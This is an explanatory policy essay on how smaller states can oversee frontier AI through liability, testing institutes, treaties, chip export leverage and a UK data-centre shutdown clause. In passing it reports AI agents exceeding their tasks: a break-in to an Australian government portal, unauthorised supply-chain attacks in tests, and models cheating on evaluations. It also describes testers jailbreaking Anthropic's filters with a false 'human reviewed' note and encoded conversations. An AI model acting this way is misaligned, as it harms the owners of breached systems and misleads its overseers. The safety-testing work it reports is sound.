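On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reported. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks or don't report incidents quickly. Ministers also accepted 18 recommendations from the taskforce's review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. They plan to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia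 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

One suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. This would deal with Hattie's objection, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the company wanted the break-in.

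It wouldn't make Australian law easier to enforce abroad. Extradition from the United States generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and American courts won't collect an Australian fine. Australia would depend on OpenAI's wish to keep doing business there. That may be enough, since OpenAI apologised publicly and promised changes without facing a charge. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in its own tests that the model didn't reliably stay within its task or ask for authorisation. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but so might bad publicity and worried customers.

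The Medicare case was simple in one respect because OpenAI both built and ran the model. When a hospital or bank runs a model built by another company, victims and courts have to decide how much blame belongs to the developer and how much to the operator.

### Who ends up paying

Victims tend to sue whoever is easiest to collect from, often a local deployer. Suppose a hospital pays €80,000 a year for foreign software, and a patient harmed by an error in the software wins €1 million from the hospital. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a contract, the hospital recovers €80,000 from the supplier and bears the other €920,000, even though the supplier could have fixed the error.

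Deployers should pay for some of the harm. A hospital decides whether a doctor checks the software's output, and it will require more careful checks if it has to pay for mistakes. But a hospital can't retrain the model, so making it pay for the developer's errors mostly discourages it from using AI.

Under the EU's directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a share from the others. A contract between companies can't reduce what they owe the victim. A hospital that only uses the software isn't on the directive's list of liable businesses, although it may still be liable for negligence under national law.

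Joint liability protects victims better than it protects local companies. If the developer has no assets that local courts can reach, a local importer or app maker pays all the damages and then has to seek reimbursement from the developer abroad. A start-up that substantially modifies a model can itself become liable as a manufacturer. Such companies will want the developer to promise to reimburse them, but smaller ones may lack the bargaining power to get this.

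Another advantage of strict liability for dangerous technology is that a developer has to consider whether a model is worth releasing at all, because it pays for the harm the model does even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however much harm its model does. But strict liability may also lead a developer to hold back a useful model, since it pays for the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

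### Harm too large for any company to pay

A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of $500 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to lose at most $50 million. Even with perfect courts and no borders, liability would give the developer only a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. A bad enough disaster might also leave no working court to hear the claim.

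The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The Medicare break-in might have been a candidate if it had caused enough damage to support a claim. But many countries rarely award punitive damages, and the Hague convention lets courts refuse to enforce the part of a foreign judgment that goes beyond compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore work best in American courts.

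Compulsory insurance is more promising for smaller states, and shipping provides a model. Under a 1992 convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate of insurance to enter a member state's port, whatever flag it flies. Victims of a spill can sue the insurer directly. If the insurance doesn't cover all the damage, they can claim from a fund that companies receiving oil pay for. A small coastal country can turn away uninsured ships, so it doesn't have to find the shipowner's assets.

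A government could similarly require a developer to show insurance from a locally licensed company before selling a model. In the earlier table, this would raise a foreign victim's chances of reaching court and collecting to roughly those of a domestic victim, and *q* would rise from 10% to 24%. Because the insurer would pay the claims, the developer would have a reason to take care only if its premium depended on its model's safety.

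Insurers may not want to cover AI liability. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a tiny fraction of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster. A month later it reported that AIG and other large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some corporate policies. Insurers can cope with many unrelated accidents, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

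A government could set the compulsory insurance at a level insurers will accept, perhaps a few hundred million dollars, and add an industry fund to pay claims above that level, as the tanker rules do. This would cover most accidents at hospitals and banks but leave the largest disasters uninsured. Insurers would still have a financial reason to demand a developer's test results before agreeing to cover the model.

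## Public testing institutes and joint action between states

A government can test an AI model itself, even if it has no legal power over the developer, whereas an insurer that asks for the developer's test results has to trust the developer. How much the government learns depends on its access. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and study it for months. A government can pay to use a hosted model once it is on sale, but by then criminals can use it too, and the model's filters hide some of what it can do. The government needs the developer's help to test a hosted model before release or with the filters off.

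### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers and has tested frontier models since November 2023. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

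Before a launch, the institute's researchers measure what the model can do. To test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, they give it hacking puzzles, then simulated networks where it must combine many steps to reach a target. In biology and chemistry, they check whether it can answer expert questions and guide a novice through laboratory work. They also try to break its safeguards and test whether it sabotages research or exceeds its instructions when it has the chance.

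The institute publishes many of its findings but withholds details that would help an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compiled two years of results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, the institute put the doubling time at a few months.

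The AI Security Institute can do some of its most useful work without anyone's agreement. In July 2026 it reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before a closed model's ability becomes available to everyone.

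Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use, and the institute found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. A test with a low limit can therefore miss a dangerous ability. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

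Few governments could afford to copy the institute. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies a British budget of around $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), about two years' funding at the existing rate.

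### How testing changed Anthropic's filters

In 2025 the institute and its American counterpart tested the filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The testers could get a request past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed this. The testers then found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. This was a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic said this led it to restructure the whole system of safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

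That year, the institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing parts of its product and retraining some of its filters. These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to choose flattering examples. Still, without a law or a fine, British officials got two American developers to change safeguards that protect people in every country.

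The institute has also seen safeguards improve more generally. Its testers once found a universal jailbreak in minutes, but needed several hours for a model of the next generation, about 40 times as long. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the developers and other outside testers were working on the same problem. Every system it had tested could still be bypassed.

### Testers without powers

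The institute can warn people about a model but has no authority to delay its release, whatever its tests find. On 28 September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, the institute reported that the model had made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter quoted by ITPro that it had tested the model before its release.

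Among smaller states' testing bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. It is short of staff, but it could follow up on a finding published by its British counterpart by demanding documents from the developer, and this would not require a treaty.

Testing has its own risks, as the institute's incidents in July showed. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack that nobody asked for, and it has since tightened the security of its test systems. A country that sets up a testing body needs secure places to run tests as well as people who can design them.

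Britain's reliance on the companies could also make its testers more cautious. The same October package included a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats, which will get up to £200 million in free model use from OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who is now Anthropic's head of international affairs, praised the plan. There is no sign that the institute has softened a finding, and its report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it has not. But a minister who wants the free model use has a reason to avoid a public argument with the companies that provide it.

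### Should access be compulsory?

Britain lost some of its voluntary access in September 2026, but a British law couldn't have overridden the White House. The loss is therefore weak evidence for a legal right of access, though it is the usual argument for one.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can refuse an outside test, and a company with an especially worrying model has the most to lose from one. Developers told the Commons business committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Former employees described commercial pressure and contract terms that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

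However, a law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers cooperate with testers. The institute's researchers have tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents, which requires much more cooperation than testing a finished product. Companies may share less with testers whose findings could lead to a ban.

The committee would address this problem by keeping the institute separate from its proposed regulator. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This only partly solves the problem, because companies would know that the regulator could act on the institute's evidence.

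Narayan said in August that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In October he went a little further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", ITPro reported. Parliament could combine the approaches by creating a power to demand access only when a developer refuses a voluntary test. Companies that already cooperate would have little reason to object, and the institute would keep its informal relationships with them. Defining a refusal would be hard, since a company could agree to a test but give the testers too little time or too slow a connection to do it properly.

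### The network of institutes

Most smaller states will never have a testing body on Britain's scale, so they depend on sharing work with other states. In May 2024 eleven governments agreed in Seoul that their new agencies would exchange information and research, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. Ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the United States, launched the resulting network that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

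Members of the network have no legal obligation to share results or act on them. The network mainly develops testing methods. In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They worked in several languages, so they could check whether safeguards are weaker outside English. In July 2026 they met in Seoul again to work on best practice for evaluations.

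Common testing methods let one country use another's results. If Japan and Canada give the same model different amounts of computing power, they can get different scores and can't tell whether the model has changed. If they use the same settings, Canada can rely on the Japanese test and spend its own money on something else.

Britain also has agreements with individual countries. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that Britain would work with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The most detailed published text is the October renewal of Britain's partnership with Canada, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two governments will develop compatible security standards and exchange sensitive reports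 through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, so the agreement doesn't guarantee Canada access to what British testers find.

### Technical standards

Smaller states have more formal power in the bodies that write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI in which each participating country's national standards body has one vote. A draft international standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Abstentions don't count.

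If 40 participating countries vote, 30 votes are enough to pass the standard and 11 can block it. The United States and China have only one vote each.

These figures understate the influence of the people who write the drafts. Many are employees of large technology companies, which can afford to send experts to meetings for years. Peru has the same vote as the United States, but its standards body may have nobody who can judge a 60-page draft on testing AI agents. The process is also slow. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, and frontier developers may release dozens of models in that time.

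A standard doesn't bind anyone until a law or contract refers to it. A health ministry can require its suppliers to meet a standard, and a judge can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. A small country that adopts an international standard can therefore more easily defend itself against a complaint from the United States than a country that writes its own.

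The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. A company can be certified under it and still release a model that helps people make weapons. A standard for frontier safety would have to specify tests and thresholds, and countries are likely to disagree much more about those.

### The Council of Europe convention

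Unlike the network's agreements, the Council of Europe's convention on AI creates duties in international law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the UK, the EU, Canada, Japan and the United States. The duties apply in full only to states that ratify the convention, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

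The convention binds governments directly and companies only through the laws those governments pass. A government that ratifies must make sure its own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also give people remedies, consider whether to ban some uses, and have a way to assess and reduce risks.

The convention is less strict about private companies. Each government must address the risks they create, but can choose between applying the convention's rules to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, allows governments to exempt national security work, and mostly exempts research until a system is ready for use. It might cover a testing accident like the ones in July if the accident threatened people's rights, but it doesn't require any developer to test a frontier model.

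The convention has no court. Its parties meet to discuss how they are carrying it out, and each reports on its progress. The convention could help a citizen whose government uses a biased system, but it gives Norway or Japan almost no new influence over what OpenAI does in California.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security directly addresses frontier models but is voluntary. Leaders agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting organised by French President Emmanuel Macron. The first countries to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Four research and civil society groups also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

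ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers of advanced models are to:

- tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them
- build in ways to interrupt a model
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties are to help build a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public database, and to warn each other about serious incidents.

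These promises would fill some of the gaps described earlier. Under a working early-warning system, Services Australia might have learned about the OpenAI break-in within days of OpenAI recording it, instead of a month later. But the text has no deadlines or sanctions, and no international authority could order a developer to stop a model, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. The text also does not settle how much access independent experts should get when a company says its secrets are at stake.

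The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain and Japan aren't on the list of signers either, though their prime ministers took part in the meeting and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* named Japan as an early supporter. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

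Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about companies that see a large advantage in breaking a promise, but smaller promises may do better. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, so putting some of the same results into a shared database would take them little effort and save a regulator in Ottawa or Nairobi a lot of work.

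### The United Nations and the G20

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call is not binding. The General Assembly, where every country has a vote, can adopt a framework by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them.

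A majority of states can still create sources of information. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States against, to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's capabilities and risks. The panel can't inspect laboratories, but it can collect and publish evidence despite US opposition.

The UK holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include both developer states. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

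Burnham has proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of criminals' hands. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and that Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

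Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups set principles that each country then put into its own law, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The comparison is good in some ways, since G20 agreements aren't legally binding, yet after 2008 most members made their banks hold more capital, and an international board reviewed their progress. But the United States wanted stricter rules abroad as well as at home then, because its own banks had just failed, whereas Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

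The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or reduce it to general phrases. The most Britain can probably get from the whole group is a common format for reporting incidents, which the United States may want for its own security after this year's attacks. Countries that want more, such as testing before release, could sign a separate text without waiting for the United States.

### Leicht's case against steering development

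Anton Leicht would advise these governments to spend their effort elsewhere. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he addresses the funders, researchers and campaigners who work on severe AI risks, many of whom want middle powers to influence AI development in the United States and China.

He starts from the claim that foreign rules can't steer American development. He thinks the EU's Code of Practice is an effective way to apply the AI Act's safety rules, but expects its enforcement to fail when a duty becomes burdensome, because the developer can then ask the US government for help. He expects international efforts to do even worse, because no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

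Leicht also thinks this approach gets weaker with use. The EU's privacy law succeeded partly because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention. Companies then built compliance systems that were hard to undo. AI is now a major political issue, so opposition forms before a law has had time to become established.

Leicht's next premise is that the attempt itself does damage. In the United States, opponents can portray safety rules as a European import. In smaller states, campaigners seem to be asking their governments to risk American retaliation for the good of the world, which makes them less persuasive on other subjects. Leicht cites their hesitation about building more computing power in Europe for fear of adding another competitor to the race. He especially criticizes a proposal by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI for middle powers to put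 pressure on the United States.

He then argues that the safety movement can't do both kinds of work, because it has few skilled people and limited goodwill. It should therefore help middle powers use AI well and withstand its harms. Criminals will target rich countries whose governments are slow to build defences. If AI replaces workers in a middle power, the income may go to American companies that its government can't easily tax. Countries that feel threatened may also start conflicts, or try to stop AI development by cutting off supplies.

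### What has happened since

Leicht wrote before the AI Office could fine anyone, and some of his premises have since been tested more than others. American threats haven't stopped the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. But Leicht also said the EU couldn't force a developer to make an expensive change, and it hasn't yet done so.

His first premise also covers only rules. Even if foreign rules can't steer American developers, foreign expertise sometimes can. Anthropic, for example, changed its filters in response to the British findings because they were useful. This influence is limited, since a developer is much less likely to accept advice to stop training a model than advice about a hole in its filter.

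The claim about lost credibility has held up better in the United States than in Britain and Canada. Trump reacted to Burnham much as Leicht predicted. But Burnham has put AI safety at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed both the Paris Call and an earlier call for control of frontier models at the UN. After a year in which AI agents broke into companies and a government website, these leaders apparently see safety as part of the national interest.

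In the main published reply on substance, described in an earlier section, Schwab and colleagues argue that rules for users leave a model's dangerous abilities in place. Resilience can make up for some of this. A hospital with good backups will recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used. Making a country resilient to an engineered pandemic is much harder, so the case for acting on the model itself is stronger for that risk.

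A government faces less of a trade-off between testing and building defences than a charity with ten employees does. Britain's October package paid for both the testing institute and a laboratory to detect biological threats. Officials can also use the institute's results to decide which defences to buy first.

### Measurement without permission

Leicht's objections mostly don't apply to measuring models and sharing incident data, because smaller states can do much of both without a developer state's consent. Testing a hosted model before release requires cooperation, as Britain found in September. But smaller states can test an open-weight model, and a Kenyan hospital can report on software it uses, without approval from anyone in Washington or Beijing.

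Sharing incident reports is particularly valuable for rare faults. Suppose a fault in one model causes one incident a year for every 1,000 organisations that use it, and ten countries each have 200 such organisations. A regulator will suspect a common cause only after seeing two similar cases. If incidents happen independently, each country can expect 0.2 a year, and the chance that it sees two or more is under 2%. The chance that at least one of the ten countries sees two or more is about 16%. If the countries pool their reports, they can expect two incidents a year, and the chance of seeing at least two rises to 59%.

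The calculation assumes that organisations report every incident and describe it in the same way. At present most don't have to report near misses, so each country would first have to change its rules. Even a small state can enforce such rules, because they are ordinary domestic law. The developer would still have to explain and fix the fault, but the ten governments could warn their own hospitals and water companies straight away.

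## Control over chips, chipmaking machines and data centres

Developers need hardware to train models, so controls on it are harder to ignore than a warning from ten governments. Four smaller states make parts of that hardware that nobody else can supply in quantity. ASML, for example, assembles the world's most advanced chipmaking machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. If the Dutch government refuses an export licence, customs officers can keep a machine in the country without help from any foreign court. ASML can't leave as easily as X left Brazil, because it would have to move a factory and thousands of engineers, but it can threaten to expand elsewhere. After it made that threat, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion in 2024 for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven.

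### From Dutch machines to finished chips

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print the fine patterns in leading AI chips. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make processors for Nvidia and others. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed them data quickly. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese companies supply many chipmaking materials, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.

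The shares below are approximate figures for 2025, and the delays are rough estimates for a complete stoppage.

| State | Product | World share | Main export law | Delay before AI chip supply falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | 100% | EU dual-use regulation and a Dutch regulation of 2023 | A year or more |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chips | 90% | Foreign Trade Act | Days or weeks |
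| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | 80% | Foreign Trade Act | Weeks to a few months |
| Japan | Photoresist | 90% | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | A few months |

Export control laws let governments require licences for exports of sensitive goods, mostly to keep them from hostile states and weapons programmes. To use these laws against an American AI developer, a government would have to argue that the developer's work threatened its own country's security. The EU export control regulation gives the Dutch government some room to do this, because it lets member states add their own controls for reasons of public security.

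The Dutch have the most complete monopoly, but using it would take the longest to have an effect. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC would keep making chips on the ones it already has. A new machine takes months to install, and a chip then takes four to six months to make, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would work faster, since the machines need constant maintenance.

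Even if chipmaking in Taiwan stopped, AI training could continue, because developers would keep the chips they already had. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave it with about a quarter of the computing power it had expected. It could also rent more. The five leading American developers used a little over a third of the world's AI compute, so they could almost triple their share by outbidding everyone else. Universities, small companies and smaller states would probably run short first.

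In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought largely from Japan. It still approved some exports, and the chipmakers kept their factories running by using stocks, buying through other countries and developing local suppliers. Some Japanese companies had lost sales by the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A complete ban would have done more damage, but it would have given buyers the same reason to find other suppliers.

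### How American rules limit the Netherlands

The United States claims control over many products made abroad. One rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%, though Washington can lower the threshold to zero. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods with no American parts if their manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment. When Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then its second-largest customer, even though neither company was American.

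The Netherlands has used its own law to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, under pressure from the United States. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China lapse, and it has not allowed any such shipments since. In September 2023 it began requiring licences to export the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than EUV, made by the Dutch company ASML. The following month, the United States extended its own rules to two less advanced ASML models, so ASML needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines to certain Chinese factories.

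In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those two models under its own licensing system, so ASML could apply for export licences in The Hague instead of Washington. That December the United States widened its rules on foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls. It also extended its control of high-bandwidth memory sold to China, without exempting South Korea. The Netherlands had kept the right to issue licences largely by adopting restrictions the United States wanted.

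None of these rules obliges ASML to sell to American customers, so the Dutch government could in principle refuse licences for machines bound for the United States. But ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and if the US government blocked their export, ASML couldn't build EUV machines for anyone. Most of ASML's machines go to Asia, so to slow OpenAI's training, the Dutch government would have to make TSMC in Taiwan promise not to produce chips for OpenAI. TSMC would face American threats if it agreed.

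China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move technology and production abroad. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and within weeks carmakers were running short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. Nexperia's chips are far less advanced than Nvidia's, but the case shows how quickly a dispute over one company can spread to other industries.

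Taiwan has a further reason to be careful about withholding chips from the United States. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", because the United States needs the chips and so has an interest in the island's security. Withholding them would put that protection at risk. It would also be very expensive, since about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from customers in North America.

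The United States has drawn these suppliers into Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August 2026, that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative" initiatives that conflict with American expectations. It is unclear whether the United States sent the letter, but a coalition that threatened to withhold chips would surely conflict with those expectations.

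### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI nevertheless want smaller states to use this kind of leverage. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a treaty that could begin without the United States or China.

Members would join a system of checks on dangerous AI research. One model for it is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The coalition would then press other states to join in several steps:

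1. Once the members account for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, they restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member crosses an agreed red line in its research, the members impose tougher export controls and targeted sanctions.
3. If it goes further, they move to broad embargoes and eventually to complete economic isolation.
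4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Members would escalate together so that no single country bore all the retaliation. The two organisations hope membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually, one superpower might join to isolate its rival, which would then have little choice but to follow.

The threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need India to join, or several countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The threshold doesn't require any of the four hardware suppliers to join, but the export controls would be much weaker without them. Taiwan would be especially difficult to include, because most countries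 don't recognise it as a state.

The plan makes sense only under strong assumptions. The two organisations think that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that keeps growing, and will then either dominate the world or lose control of the technology. If they are right, even a severe trade war may be worth accepting to prevent this. A government that expects slower progress would give up trade and American protection to prevent something it doesn't think will happen.

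Leicht thinks smaller states can't steer American AI development. He calls the paper honest about what success would take, but objects that its plan has no "off-ramps" and offers "great rewards for defection". The United States could offer the Netherlands tariff relief and guaranteed access to frontier models if it kept allowing exports of ASML's machines, while threatening Japan separately. If South Korea withheld memory chips, the American company Micron could sell more of its own.

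One co-author of the paper accepts that this is a good point and suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. This only partly answers it, since the remaining members would have to impose the penalties just as the coalition was weakening. The co-author's better answer is that governments must sincerely believe superintelligence threatens their survival, because a country that expects a superpower to control it completely is harder to bribe with lower tariffs.

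Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence first if they thought it was only a few years away. The two organisations admit that isolation might then fail, which is why they want to start early. They also see the self-defence clause as a fallback and hope that economic measures could at least delay development. The clause has little basis in existing law, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence in response to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The clause would also make the treaty much harder for cautious governments to sign.

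How much time the coalition could gain depends on how fast the superpowers could replace what they lost. In a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), the researchers expect superpowers to build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), however, argues that money and political will can't reproduce decades of specialised learning.

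China's experience supports the sceptics so far. Six years after China lost access to EUV machines, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip. The United States would start from a better position because it hosts ASML's light-source factory, Micron's memory plants and a TSMC factory in Arizona. A delay of a few years might matter a great deal if researchers were close to solving a safety problem, but much less if governments had no plan for using the time.

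Leicht calls using supply-chain leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might still try it. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a less ambitious bargain in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI, and are willing to sell to China if Washington refuses. This would be easier for Washington to accept than a halt to research. But selling to China would conflict with American rules on foreign-made products, so the Netherlands would risk ASML's supply of American parts if it carried out the threat.

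### Data centres on home soil

A government can regulate a data centre without having a monopoly. It can inspect the building, require a licence, control the electricity connection or order the operator to switch off the machines.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make Ofcom the regulator of medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and of the very largest that companies run for themselves. Their operators would have to manage security risks and report incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Operators would also have to register details such as names and addresses, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) explains. Ofcom could use a name and address to locate a data centre, but not to find out whether anyone is training a frontier model there.

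### The British shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause that would let ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in it, during an emergency. ControlAI supported the clause, and eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre contributed, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

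Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they couldn't reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel it or order compensation.

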